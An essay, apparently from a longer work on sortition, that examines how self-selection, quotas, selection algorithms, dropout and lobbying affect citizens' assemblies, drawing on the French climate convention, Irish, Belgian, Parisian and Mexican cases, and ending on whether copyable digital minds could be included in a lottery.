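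Low acceptance would do little harm if people refused at random. Jacquet (2017), whose work Spada and Peixoto summarise, found six kinds of reason for refusing: people concentrate on their private lives, doubt their political ability, avoid public meetings, have a clash of dates, feel alienated from politics or expect the assembly to change nothing. So the people who accept probably have more free time, confidence and interest in politics than those who refuse. A cleaner who works weekends is more likely to have a clash of dates than a manager who doesn't.

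The best-documented gap is in education. Achen says that well-educated people had more than double their proportionate share of seats in the assemblies held in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands between 2004 and 2007, and that assemblies therefore have "an educated upper-middle-class accent". Many facilitators now set a quota for education, which removes this gap. It is reasonable to infer that richer people accept invitations more often, but neither Achen nor Spada and Peixoto give figures for income.

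Elections produce a much larger distortion. An essay by Peixoto and Guilherme Lessa, reproduced in DemocracySpot's *New publication*, cites Nicholas Carnes's finding that millionaires are about 3 per cent of Americans but a majority of Congress, while working-class people are half of the population but 2 per cent of Congress. Millionaires' share of Congress is more than sixteen times their share of the population, compared with a doubling for one privileged group in Achen's assemblies. In an assembly chosen by lot, the richest 1 per cent would get only about 2 seats in 100 even if they accepted invitations at twice the usual rate. Self-selection mostly benefits the comfortable middle class.

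### What quotas can correct

Suppose facilitators send 20,000 invitations for an assembly of 100, and 4 per cent of people accept, giving a pool of 800. People on very low incomes make up 10 per cent of the population but only 16 of the 800. A simple lottery from the pool would give them 2 seats on average, while a quota matching their share of the population would give them 10.

Each of the 16 then has a 62.5 per cent chance of a seat, while the other 784 volunteers compete for 90 seats and have an 11.5 per cent chance each. The unequal odds make up for the lower acceptance rate among people on very low incomes, though they may look unfair to the 784. About 2,000 of the letters went to people on very low incomes and 18,000 to everyone else, so both groups get one seat for every 200 letters.

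The quota cannot make the 16 low-income people who accepted typical of the 1,984 who did not. Only 0.8 per cent of the low-income group accepted, against 4.4 per cent of the others. They are likely to be unusually confident or interested in politics for people in their position, and the 10 who get seats may see a question about rent or benefits differently from their neighbours. Sending more letters to poor areas would bring in more low-income volunteers. Facilitators would need to send the low-income group about 11,000 letters instead of 2,000 to give its volunteers the same chance of a seat as everyone else in the pool, and the people who replied might still be unusual.

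Adding quotas soon becomes impractical. Spada and Peixoto imagine quotas for age, income, education and region, each split into five equal groups, plus a gender quota with two. A panel would need 1,250 members to include one person from every combination, while the median minipublic in the OECD database has 40. Facilitators also can't set quotas for traits they don't measure, such as shyness. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) list gender, age, ethnicity, education and political opinion as the usual quotas in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*. Income isn't among them, though some assemblies have a quota for socio-economic status.

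### Getting a seat by giving false answers

Facilitators usually rely on what volunteers say about themselves. If one well-off person in the pool of 800 claims to have a very low income, 17 people compete for the 10 seats reserved for that group, and the liar's chance of selection rises from 11.5 to about 59 per cent. If 16 well-off people do this, they will on average take half of those seats. Age is easy to check, but checking income would mean asking for payslips or tax records, which might put off the people the quota is meant to attract.

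A wealthy interest might be able to gain seats without anyone lying. Suppose an industry employs 1 per cent of the population and urges all its employees to accept if they get a letter. About 200 of the 20,000 letters will reach them. If 40 per cent of them accept while everyone else stays at 4 per cent, the pool of 872 people will include 80 employees, who can expect about 9 seats in 100 instead of 1. Income quotas might not prevent this, because the employees could come from every income group. Achen fears a similar surge from angry citizens in hard times.

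The industry still could not get more of its people into the pool than had received letters, though this limit would matter less if an owner could add copies of a digital mind. An open invitation has no such limit. In another essay on DemocracySpot, Spada and Peixoto describe an online town hall held by the Obama White House, where people posted questions and cast about 3.6 million votes on them. After a campaign by NORML, which lobbies for legal marijuana, seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget were about legalising the drug. Spada and Peixoto conclude that random invitations make capture harder but don't rule it out. The evidence supports this claim better than Bagg's stronger one.

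### How algorithms fill the seats

In the low-income example, any sensible method gives the same odds because there is only one quota to satisfy. A typical medium-sized assembly has 20 to 30 overlapping quotas. A huge number of panels may satisfy all of them, and somebody has to decide how likely each panel should be.

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) proposed making selection probabilities in the pool as close to equal as the quotas allow. Hennig, of the Sortition Foundation, was one of the five researchers. Closeness to equality can be measured in several ways. The measure they first proposed, Leximin, raises the lowest probability in the pool as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Facilitators now widely use algorithms of this kind through free software.

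Leximin raises the lowest chances of selection but does not cap the highest. Suppose a panel of 10 must have 5 men and 5 women, and also 5 graduates and 5 non-graduates. The pool has 50 male graduates, 50 female graduates, 50 female non-graduates and one male non-graduate, Tom. The quotas require equal numbers of female graduates and male non-graduates, so a panel can include a female graduate only if it includes Tom, and then only one. Leximin gives each female graduate the highest equal chance possible, 2 per cent, which puts Tom on every panel.

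Leximin gives each of the 50 people a 2 per cent chance of selection, the highest chance that all of them can have. A male graduate who guesses this can guarantee himself a seat by claiming to have no degree.

The opposite approach, Minimax, makes the highest selection probability as low as possible. In this example it removes any reason to lie, but each female graduate has only about one chance in 500 of being selected. In real pools it often leaves many people with no chance.

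Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, tried to avoid both extremes with a method they call Goldilocks. It minimises the sum of two ratios, the highest probability to the average and the average to the lowest. If everyone had equal chances, the sum would be 2. Facilitators can give the second ratio extra weight if they care more about people with poor odds. With equal weights, Tom's chance in the example is 47 per cent, which makes the two ratios equal.

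de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, have a different aim. Their method, called maximum entropy after a mathematical measure of randomness, gives every valid panel the same chance. One could do this by picking 10 people at random, checking the quotas and starting again if the group fails. About one group in 175 would pass in Tom's pool, but with 25 quotas the process could go on almost forever. Their algorithm gets the same result by counting the valid ways to complete a partly filled panel.

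| Method | Tom's chance | Each female graduate | Everyone else | A male graduate who claims to have no degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 2% | 8% | 100% |
| Minimax | 9.8% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Goldilocks | 47% | 0.9% | 9.1% | 33% |
| Maximum entropy | 37% | 0.7% | 9.3% | 31% |

Tom's pool is an extreme case, and the methods did better on real ones. Baharav and Flanigan tested Goldilocks on data from actual assemblies. In most of them, the lowest chance of selection was nearly as high as Leximin could make it and the highest was nearly as low as Minimax could make it, which is not always possible. They also proved that a larger pool reduces what liars can gain, as long as it contains many people of every type. Tom's pool doesn't, which is why lying still helps there under Goldilocks. Their proofs assume that liars know the algorithm and everyone's details. They made this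 assumption deliberately pessimistic and don't claim that volunteers behave this way.

The maximum-entropy algorithm worked on 78 of the 86 real selection problems that de Azevedo and Gölz tried, and failed only where there were unusually many quotas. People's chances of selection were less equal than under the methods designed to equalise them, but more equal than under an older method from the Sortition Foundation. The algorithm's panels also included a wider mix of trait combinations. When de Azevedo and Gölz ignored one set of quotas, such as age, these panels were more likely to meet it by chance than those from the equalising algorithms, which spread the probability over only a few panels, while even Tom's small pool allows about 7 trillion. This could be useful where facilitators set no quota for income, although no method can select poor people who are not in the pool.

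Unpredictability also makes bribery harder. A lobby that knew the pool could bribe Tom before a Leximin draw, sure that he would serve, but under maximum entropy it would probably waste its money. De Azevedo and Gölz also have a version for facilitators who want both unpredictability and nearly equal selection probabilities. The facilitators fix the probabilities in advance, and the method makes the draw as random as those probabilities allow.

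None of this would help if facilitators could secretly rerun the draw until they liked the result. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) therefore studied how to turn the algorithm's output into a simple lottery that people can watch. In practice, facilitators publish an anonymised list of panels, usually 1,000, and draw one live. A volunteer who appears on 115 of the panels can see that she has an 11.5 per cent chance. Baharav and Flanigan found that Goldilocks loses almost nothing when converted into such a lottery. The public can then check the draw, but can't tell from it whether the volunteers told the truth or why facilitators chose those quotas.

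### Members who drop out

Months often pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members drop out in that time. Assos and colleagues found, in data they collected on 22 Canadian and 3 US assemblies, that young people, indigenous people, racial minorities, people with the least education and people in less permanent housing dropped out at much higher rates than others. They think the likely causes are sudden problems, such as illness, a late work commitment, or a loss of childcare or transport, which are harder to overcome without money. They did not test this explanation, but the differences by housing and education are the most direct sign that resources affect who takes a seat.

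If each of the 10 low-income members in the earlier example had a 20 per cent chance of dropping out, the assembly would lose 2 of them on average and have only about an 11 per cent chance of keeping all 10. Facilitators usually choose alternates in advance, but often by guesswork or by assuming that everyone is equally likely to drop out. Assos and colleagues instead estimated each member's risk from past assemblies and picked the alternates who would best restore the quotas. On real data, this method kept panels closer to their quotas than current practice did, and it used fewer alternates.

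Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, found that the method often gives some people in the pool a 100 per cent chance of being chosen, which is Tom's problem again. Their algorithm chooses a panel that should still meet the quotas after people leave, while keeping everyone's chance between a minimum and a maximum that facilitators set. It also allows for mistakes in the estimated dropout risks, and for a storm or a badly chosen date that makes many members drop out together. Making people's chances more equal, by bringing the minimum and maximum closer together, left the final panel further from its quotas.

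### Doubts about representativeness

Spada and Peixoto think people should stop defending minipublics as representative of the public, partly because the panels are small. If 60 per cent of the public supports a policy, the share of supporters on a random panel of 40 could easily be anywhere from 45 to 75 per cent before deliberation begins. This sampling error is as likely to help the poor as the rich, and a larger panel reduces it. Self-selection matters more for the political power of wealth because it skews every panel in the same direction, whatever its size.

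In *How representative is it really?*, Redman, Spada and Peixoto discuss Redman's rule that any recommendation needs at least 80 per cent support, so that a few unrepresentative members cannot change the result. With that much support, the public would probably agree even if the panel were somewhat unrepresentative. But the rule also lets 21 members out of 100 block a proposal, which helps anyone who benefits from the status quo.

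A skewed panel may also lose the public's trust. *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, a survey experiment with 1,308 participants, found that people saw a decision as considerably more legitimate when a minipublic was involved. Even minor biases in who sat on it substantially reduced that gain, and larger ones could eliminate it.

Achen concludes that assemblies drawn from volunteers will inevitably be unrepresentative, and wants them only as one part of a larger system. Spada and Peixoto suggest using them to correct particular failures of inclusion. If developers and business owners dominate a city's planning meetings and renters seldom come, the city could convene a panel with seats reserved for renters and pay them to attend. This use of the lottery is more modest, but it directly targets the influence of wealth and doesn't require the panel to mirror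 the whole city.

Their criticism is most damaging to Guerrero, whose indicative representation works only if the members are a fair sample. Landemore has a similar problem, since an equal chance of being invited does not give people an equal chance of power if only some can afford to accept. Bagg's juries do not need to resemble the public, so they could still work with a somewhat skewed membership, provided that the skew did not favour the officials they judge.

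### Pay, childcare and compulsory service

Paying members and providing childcare would help with two known obstacles, clashes with work and the sudden problems that make people drop out. They would do much less for someone who dislikes meetings or thinks the government will ignore the result. Spada and Peixoto agree that better messages and incentives could lead more people to accept invitations, since both have raised voter turnout. But nobody knows how large the effect would be, or whether high pay would bring biases of its own. A large payment might attract people who are short of money but have plenty of free time, and still miss a single parent with two jobs.

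Some supporters expect more people to accept invitations once assemblies become a familiar part of government, but the figures so far do not support this. Belgium and Ireland have much more experience with assemblies than Georgia or Bologna, yet their acceptance rates were lower. With only four places and different topics, the comparison cannot show that experience makes no difference.

The lottery itself may do less for inclusion than the recruitment and payments that go with it. Facilitators of minipublics often spend tens of thousands of dollars on these, while a town that announces an open meeting spends almost nothing. Spada and Peixoto write in a DemocracySpot essay that they know of only one study comparing random and open invitations to otherwise similar events. That study, by Griffin and colleagues (2015), found little difference in who came. One study isn't conclusive, but it suggests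 that spending money on outreach would make open meetings more inclusive too.

Owen and Smith favour compulsory service, as does Bagg, and in theory it would stop people from refusing. But Spada and Peixoto point out that juries in the United States are often whiter, older and more educated than the population, despite the legal duty to serve. Courts take names from incomplete lists and excuse people for whom service would be a hardship, so the poorest are still likely to be missing. Achen adds that a state would have to use the police to make unwilling people attend, or spend heavily on persuading them.

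Compulsory service would probably work best when it is short, as on Bagg's juries, and fewer people would be excused for hardship if the state replaced their lost wages in full.

### What would settle the question

Facilitators could cheaply test whether better pay and free childcare bring in more poor people by varying the invitation letters. They might send 20,000 letters, with a random half offering generous pay and free childcare and the rest offering the usual terms. Each half would reach about 2,000 people from the poorest fifth of the population. If 40 of these people accepted the usual terms and 80 accepted the better ones, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. Facilitators would need to know the incomes of people who never replied, which they could estimate from neighbourhood data or, where the law allows it, take from tax records. Tax records would also show how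 many volunteers had lied about their incomes.

It is harder to find out whether the people who refuse would decide differently. Facilitators could put the same question, say on rent control, to two kinds of panel, one recruited in the usual way and the other from people who first refused and then accepted for much higher pay. They would need several panels of each kind, since one persuasive member may sway any single group. If the two kinds regularly reached different conclusions, quotas would not be enough to make volunteers represent the public. If they agreed, Achen's objection would be much weaker. Spada and Peixoto know of no case in which anyone has taken even the simpler step of dividing one large representative sample into parallel panels.

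## What wealth can still reach after the members are drawn

A fair draw keeps money out of the choice of members, but somebody still has to pay for the assembly, write its question and choose its experts, and somebody else decides what to do with its recommendations. A wealthy interest could try to influence any of these people, or the members themselves. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which met from October 2019 to June 2020, is the most useful test so far because France's president had promised to act on its proposals, and many of them would have cost large companies money.

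### Who paid and who set the question

In late 2018 the French government planned to raise its carbon tax while cutting taxes for the rich. Protesters in yellow vests occupied roundabouts for months. President Emmanuel Macron responded in April 2019 by announcing an assembly of 150 randomly chosen people, who would propose fairer climate measures. He promised that, "without filter", he would put their proposals to a referendum or parliament, or turn them directly into regulations.

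The state paid for the assembly, which cost €6.7 million, up from a planned €4.5 million (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022, *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*). The Carnegie Endowment (2020) put the budget at nearly ten times that of the United Kingdom's climate assembly. Members received €84 a day, plus help with childcare and lost income. Public funding meant that no company had control over the budget, but the members depended on money from the government that had planned the disputed tax. They asked for a seventh weekend and got it, though a sponsor who disliked their direction might have refused.

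The prime minister named Thierry Pech and Laurence Tubiana, both from think tanks, to co-chair the governance committee, which planned the agenda. They appointed 13 more people from think tanks, unions, businesses and universities, so organised interests, including business, had seats on the committee. The members chosen by lot held only 2 of the 17 seats, which rotated among them. Three guarantors checked that the process was impartial.

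The prime minister also set the members' goal, which was to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". The committee then split the subject into five themes (housing, work, transport, food and consumption) and assigned members to them by lot. None of them was about generating electricity. When the proposals appeared, the environmental lawyer Nicolas Gossement complained that they left out nuclear power, the source of about 70 per cent of French electricity (Feertchak, 2020, *The Citizen Convention for the Climate does not meet with unanimity*, Le Figaro). The choice of themes may explain the omission, but there is no evidence that anyone chose them to protect an industry.

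The way an assembly's topic is framed can favour richer people even without lobbying. Evaluators of the Global Assembly, which brought together people from many countries to discuss the climate, thought its framing might have helped the better off because it steered discussion towards cutting emissions and away from adapting to a hotter climate.

The French members did push back on one large question, a national carbon tax. The government had chosen the assembly's topic and probably wanted the tax, experts kept recommending it, and some observers suspected that Macron had convened the assembly to get it approved. In private questionnaires, a small majority of members supported the tax at first, but the members rejected it at a full session, where a few of them told the expert presenting it not to treat them like children. They later accepted a carbon tax only at the European level.

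### Experts, advisers and lawyers

About 130 experts addressed the convention or helped it write, nearly one for each member. Other climate assemblies have had one expert for every two or three members. A permanent group of technical advisers (14 or 19 people, depending on the account) and six or seven lawyers also worked with the members throughout. The committee considered having opposing experts debate, as rival advocates would before Bagg's oversight juries, but decided that this format did not suit climate change. It relied instead on inviting varied speakers, some of whom the members picked.

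Industry speakers did address the members. The head of the company that runs the Paris airports began with the climate in the time of the dinosaurs. A member interrupted to say that they knew all this, and asked what it would take to reduce short flights. When the executive went on to describe his airports as a model of environmental responsibility, the members plainly did not believe him. This documented attempt at persuasion by a large company failed, but a speech to 150 people in front of a row of researchers is about the mildest way a company can try to influence an assembly.

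The advisers had more influence than the outside speakers. Near the end of the process, members of the housing group received a 34-page text that the technical advisers had written from the group's recommendations. Six pages in, the members began to object that the advisers had added fines, bans and penalties that the group had never discussed. The group wanted incentives first, and compulsion mainly for institutions. The advisers corrected the text that weekend. The episode may show that the members were alert, but a less attentive group might have let some of the additions through.

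The lawyers then put the proposals into legal language so that Macron could use them directly. Some committee members from the official council that hosted the convention argued that citizens should not vote on this wording. As a compromise, the committee held an online session for 68 citizens, who could reject a legal text if at least 15 of them voted against it. They rejected 5 of 95 texts, which suggests either that the lawyers had kept to the proposals or that most of the citizens could not tell whether they had.

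At the final session, members voted on 44 blocks of up to 13 proposals each. They rejected only one, a 28-hour working week, and passed the other 43, which held 149 proposals. All but one of those blocks passed with at least 85 per cent support. Voting by block makes it hard to remove a single weak proposal from a popular group. Only days before the vote, the technical advisers supplied rough estimates of how much each block would cut emissions. Nobody had worked out whether the whole plan would meet the target.

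Giraudet and colleagues, about 30 researchers with wide access to the discussions, found that the committee's framing had significant effects but that members kept their freedom of choice. Their access makes this the best evidence on what happened in the sessions. However, one of the researchers, Landemore, already favoured giving lawmaking power to such assemblies. The observers also followed a rule to keep their distance, so they could not observe private phone calls.

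Gossement thought the result was "an experts' report". If he was right, the experts pushed it towards stricter environmental rules, against the interests of companies such as airlines. The convention therefore supports half of Bagg's worry about facilitators. Staff and advisers could affect the text, but there is no sign that wealthy interests controlled them.

### Who speaks and who persuades

The membership itself can also be unequal. In the French convention, managers and professionals made up 13.8 per cent of the members but 9.2 per cent of the population, while skilled industrial workers made up 8.2 per cent of the members and 13.3 per cent of the population. The gap in education was smaller. The panel did not match the population even though the selection used quotas for both type of job and education. About a dozen members became well known through the media. At least six later joined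 leading parties and ran for office, and some won. Selection by lot had given these people the political careers that, on Bagg's account, make officials easier to influence.

Early studies of who talks in small groups had discouraging results. Strodtbeck, James and Hawkins (1957), in *Social Status in Jury Deliberations*, played a recorded trial to people from the ordinary jury pools of Chicago and St Louis and had them reach a verdict. Men spoke more than women, and people in higher-status jobs spoke more than those in lower-status ones. Business owners took nearly twice as large a share of the talk as labourers. The other jurors also tended to see the high-status members as more competent. These were real jurors hearing a mock case, but the study is about seventy years old, and the groups had no trained facilitator to draw out quiet members.

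The rules of discussion can change the pattern. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker had 94 groups of five people discuss how to share out income, varying the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. Women generally spoke less and had less authority than men. The gap disappeared when a few women sat in a group that had to agree unanimously, and so needed their consent, or when many women sat in one that decided by majority. The result suggests that facilitators should consider the voting rule and the gender mix of each table together, though the participants were students and local residents in a laboratory, with much less at stake than members of a citizens' assembly.

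People who talk more do not always persuade more. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin, Sood and colleagues tested persuasion directly using 21 Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, discuss the issues in moderated small groups, and answer it again. For 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue, they checked whether the group's average opinion had moved towards the view its socially advantaged members held at the start. They found no regular or strong movement towards that view, and a faint tendency in the opposite direction.

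That is reassuring, and the sample is much larger than in most research on minipublics, but one of the researchers, James Fishkin, invented the Deliberative Poll. Its participants also fill in their questionnaires privately and write nothing together. The French members, by contrast, spent nine months drafting joint proposals, which gives people who write easily and have free evenings more chances to shape the result. English speakers also had easier access to information in the Global Assembly, which used English to connect its participants.

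None of these studies measures the influence of great wealth, because a random group of 150 will seldom include anyone very rich. At worst, they show a manager talking more than a warehouse worker. Good facilitation can reduce that difference, but facilitators can't control a company that spends millions on advertising outside the assembly.

### Lobbying before and after the report

The French organisers encouraged members to meet businesses, unions and politicians between weekends, rather than isolating them as courts isolate jurors. Associations also approached some members. From the sixth weekend, when the members had been meeting for five months, the committee closed the group discussions and the drafting to outsiders to stop anyone from interfering with the text.

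Most companies seem not to have tried very hard to influence the French convention at this stage. *Who's after the French “Citizens' Climate Convention”?* (Verheecke and Petitjean, 2021), an investigation by a group that monitors corporate lobbying, found that business did not take the convention very seriously at first. That changed in June 2020, when the members published proposals to restrict advertising, domestic flights, heavy cars and synthetic fertiliser, and Macron repeated his promise.

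Air France hired a lobbying firm to work on the convention's proposals. The food industry's trade association wrote a letter, later published by a campaign group, opposing a ban on advertising junk food. A drivers' association, which gets about two thirds of its budget from corporate donations, launched a petition against "anti-drivers measures" and claimed more than 400,000 signatures. The aerospace manufacturer Safran invited some members to visit one of its factories in October 2020, four months after they had finished their report. By then the members could influence only public opinion and the later review of the government's response.

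Other claims are less secure. Verheecke and Petitjean say, citing unnamed sources, that the television group TF1 lobbied against the limits on advertising. They also say that industrial groups with an interest in the outcome own several of the media outlets that attacked the members most fiercely, such as Le Figaro, which belongs to the aircraft maker Dassault. This gives the owners a motive, but it does not show that they ordered any article. Companies had to declare their lobbying only after the fact, so the official register could not yet confirm much of this when the investigation appeared.

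The government supplied some of the industry's arguments. France's civil aviation authority estimated in an unpublished study that a green tax on air fares would cost €3 billion and 70,000 jobs, and airlines widely repeated the figures. Critics said the study left out the tax's environmental and economic benefits. The head of the car industry's lobby was a former minister. Bagg describes both of these routes of capture, a shared outlook and careers that cross between government and industry. The lottery had no effect on them because the civil servants and ministers involved were not chosen by lot.

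Verheecke and Petitjean call the campaign successful, but it is hard to be sure how much it affected the outcome, because other pressures were also at work. The pandemic had just hit airlines and carmakers badly, and the government had its own reasons to worry about jobs and about angering drivers again.

### What became of the 149 proposals

A week after the final session, Macron accepted 146 of the proposals and rejected three. He refused to rewrite the preamble of the constitution because he thought it would place nature above human liberties. He refused to lower the motorway speed limit after seeing the reaction to an earlier cut on rural roads. He also refused a 4 per cent tax on company dividends to pay for climate measures, saying it would make France less competitive. This proposal would have fallen most directly on the owners of capital. More than 70 per cent of the members who voted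 on financing had also supported new taxes on wealth and higher income tax on households earning over €250,000 a year. France did not restore the general wealth tax that Macron had replaced in 2018.

The members could have tried to bypass parliament on the technical measures, because the prime minister's instructions allowed them to recommend a referendum, but a majority voted against holding one. They asked for referendums only on a new crime of serious environmental destruction and on two changes to the constitution. Macron took forward only one of the constitutional changes, and parliament never agreed on its wording, so no referendum took place.

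The government put its climate bill to parliament in February 2021, and legislators proposed more than 7,000 amendments. Even the government estimated that the measures would deliver between half and two thirds of the required cut in emissions. Its official climate advisers thought the figure was lower.

Counts of the surviving proposals differ. The government claimed that it had put 75 into effect and was working on another 71, according to Modern Ghana's *Citizens panel slams French government response*. DW, the German broadcaster, counted fewer than half of the proposals in the bill and quoted a member, the architect William Aucant, as saying that ministers "just picked what they wanted". Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) published the fullest count four years later, in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*.

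| Who judged | When | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The French government | Early 2021 | 75 proposals implemented, 71 under way |
| DW | Early 2021 | Fewer than half in the climate bill |
| The members | February 2021 | 2.5 out of 10 for how far the government's response would meet the target fairly |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | 2025 | 20 per cent implemented, 51 per cent implemented in modified form |

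The government's two figures add up to 146, the number of proposals Macron had not rejected, so it apparently counted everything it had started. The members judged the likely effect on emissions and fairness, and about 20 of them seem to have given zero to nearly everything as a protest. The 2025 study is the most useful of the four because it is independent of the government and looks at the longer term. Its results work out to about 30 proposals adopted intact, 76 altered and 43 not adopted. The European Climate Foundation originally commissioned it, and Tubiana, the convention's co-chair, led that foundation for years. The sponsor therefore had an interest in showing that the convention mattered, though this does not make the figures wrong.

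Proposals counted as "modified" vary widely in how much they were changed. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours, which spared most of the routes. This counts as one modified proposal, as would a small change to a rule on school meals.

Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government preferred recommendations based on incentives to those based on regulation. The industries had been asking for this, but a government might also choose it by itself after months of protest over a fuel tax. The same study found that more detailed recommendations did better, which gives the lawyers and advisers who supply the detail more influence on the result.

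Dimitri Courant, a political scientist who observed the convention, described it in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (2021) as a warning about a state making a promise it could not keep. He was writing before parliament had finished with the bill, but the prime minister had told the members much the same at their first meeting. Under the constitution, their proposals had to go through government and parliament to become law. Officials learned from the episode, and when France held a second convention, on the end of life, and a third in 2025, on schools, organisers made clear that the members would not be writing laws.

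### Ireland, eastern Belgium and Paris

Ireland's assemblies had a better route to a decision, because only a referendum can change the Irish constitution. In 2016 the Irish government convened an assembly of 99 citizens and a Supreme Court judge to consider, among other questions, the constitutional ban on abortion. Most members recommended legal abortion, and 64 per cent favoured allowing it early in pregnancy without requiring the woman to give a reason. In May 2018 about 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the ban. An earlier convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians had recommended same-sex marriage, which voters approved in 2015, and a lower minimum age for presidents, which they rejected.

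The referendum gave elected politicians much less room to pick only the recommendations they liked, but it opened the question to campaign money. In the last weeks before the abortion vote, Facebook blocked advertisements from abroad and Google stopped all advertising about the referendum, so two companies had to decide how much outside money could reach Irish voters. The Irish cases were also moral disputes in which few large firms had profits at stake, so they are weak evidence of how an assembly would withstand an industry.

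The same Irish assembly also discussed climate change, making it one of the first three national climate assemblies, alongside the French and British ones that *Reimagining the making of climate law and policy in citizens' assemblies* compares. Four fifths of its members said they would pay higher taxes on activities that emit a lot of carbon. The French members, meeting after the yellow vest protests, refused a national carbon tax. National circumstances may explain the difference, but so may the way the facilitators in each country presented the tax.

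Permanent bodies take some of these choices away from the government of the day. The German-speaking community of eastern Belgium (Ostbelgien), which Revel used to calculate the chance of serving, set one up in 2019. A council of 24 citizens, drawn from people who have already sat in an assembly, serves for 18 months, chooses the topics and convenes assemblies of 25 to 50 people. The regional parliament has to discuss the recommendations with the members and give reasons for any it rejects.

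A company that wanted to keep a question off the agenda would have to persuade a changing group of citizens rather than one minister. But the permanent secretariat stays while the citizens rotate, which is the weakness Landa and Pevnick found in Owen and Smith's plan. The topics have included elderly care, schooling and housing. These might interest a builder or the owner of a nursing home, but a multinational company has little to gain in a community of fewer than 80,000 people.

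Paris created a permanent assembly of 100 residents in 2021. Its members serve for about a year and can write proposals that go to the elected city council for a vote. In July 2024 the council adopted homelessness measures that the assembly had drafted. This is unusually direct access to lawmaking for a body chosen by lot, and the assembly's own text reached the vote, which often did not happen with the French convention's text. However, the city pays the assembly's staff, and the council that created the assembly could abolish it. Measures to help homeless people also do not threaten an organised industry's profits in the way that a limit on rents or short-term lets would.

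### Drawing candidates by lot in Mexico

Mexico's MORENA party, which contested its first election in 2015, has put people chosen by lot into the national parliament. It used a lottery to fill two thirds of the places on its lists for the lower house, because its founders wanted to stop factions from controlling nominations. Local members in each of 300 districts voted for five men and five women, and the party drew names from these 3,000 at a televised event supervised by notaries. As in Florence, people had to be approved before their names could be drawn. The party's national council chose who filled every third place.

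The lottery did bring in people whom wealth usually keeps out. Eight of the 18 deputies who entered parliament this way had no education beyond school. Among deputies elected from the lists of the other main parties, 94 per cent had a university degree, while fewer than a fifth of Mexican adults had been to university. None of the lottery's winners needed a rich backer, since voters chose between parties and candidates on the lists did not have to campaign. But their neighbours in the party had picked them, so they were not a random sample of the public, and 57 per cent had led a union, student group or similar organisation.

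Mexico also provides something close to an experiment, because chance decided the order of names on the list and therefore who got a seat. Turnout in 2018 was 1.9 percentage points higher in municipalities that had a deputy chosen by lot than in those whose candidate was too low on the list to get a seat. MORENA's share of the vote was about 5 points higher. The gain in turnout came mainly from places whose deputy had no higher education, and it was largest in poor areas, where fewer people usually vote. The number of deputies is small, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

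Once in parliament, these deputies behaved much like any others. They voted with the majority of their party 97.2 per cent of the time, and their municipalities received no more federal money than the comparison group. Party discipline probably made it pointless to bribe one of them, as Owen and Smith would expect, but it also meant that anyone who won over the party leadership gained the deputies' votes. The law at the time barred them from running in the next election, but nobody has measured whether companies offered them gifts or jobs. Mexico's experience suggests that a lottery can change who sits in parliament while party leaders still decide how they vote.

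### Too weak to be worth lobbying

Assemblies have so far faced little of the pressure that supporters say they can resist. Most minipublics have only given advice, which governments have often ignored, so an industry would gain little by corrupting one. Bagg's critics could point to dozens without a known bribery scandal, but that is weak evidence that assemblies with more power would resist bribery.

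Suppose a proposal would cost an airline €100 million, and one recommendation in five becomes law unaltered. A campaign that made the members 10 percentage points less likely to recommend the proposal would save the airline €2 million on average, or €10 million if the members' decision were binding. The airline can also wait until the members have made their recommendation, then lobby a handful of ministers it already knows, or do nothing if the recommendation is harmless.

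The French industries did little while the members were meeting and a great deal when the proposals reached the government. Macron had made his promise before the convention started, so companies either did not believe him or did not expect such strict proposals. The members' independence during those nine months is therefore weak evidence that they could have resisted a serious campaign, but better evidence that ordinary people can stand up to experts, officials and the occasional chief executive.

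Trial juries are partial evidence against this concern. They can order a company to pay huge sums, yet proven bribery is rare, and companies respond mainly by hiring better lawyers and consultants who study jurors. This supports Bagg's juries, which serve briefly on narrow questions, more than Guerrero's legislatures, whose members serve for three years.

Researchers could test ordinary persuasion without giving anyone power. They could ask many panels to consider the same tax on air fares and expose half of them to a well-funded campaign of advertisements, sponsored research and invitations to visit factories. If support were 10 points lower in those panels, the lottery would have protected little beyond the choice of members. Ten panels of 50 people on each side would probably be too few, because members persuade one another, so 500 people would not give 500 independent opinions. Researchers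 would need several dozen panels.

Researchers could not ethically offer members bribes or jobs, so the effect of such offers could be tested only in a body with real power. A city might let juries chosen by lot make binding decisions on some of its large contracts, selected at random, and leave the rest to councillors. It would have to publish every contact between bidders and decision-makers, and track which jurors and councillors later took jobs with the winners. If prices were lower and such jobs rarer where juries had decided, the case for giving lot-drawn bodies real power would rest on much more than the good record of advisory ones. The test would have to run for several years, since companies would need time to learn how to influence a jury.

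## Whether a lottery can include digital minds that can be copied

A lottery keeps money out of the draw only if rich people cannot pay to add names to the list. They can hardly do so with humans, because nobody can manufacture adult citizens and a rich person's children may grow up to disagree with their parent. But Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a computer could copy a fully developed mind almost at once, whereas humans take nine months to produce a baby. If every copy had its own entry in the draw, an owner with enough computers could buy many of the seats.

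A country could prevent this by excluding all digital minds, but that would be unjust if some of them had as good a claim to a say as people do.

### Who has a claim to a say

Theorists of democracy usually explain who should be a member by one of two principles: people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests (the all-affected principle), or in the laws they have to obey (the all-subjected principle).

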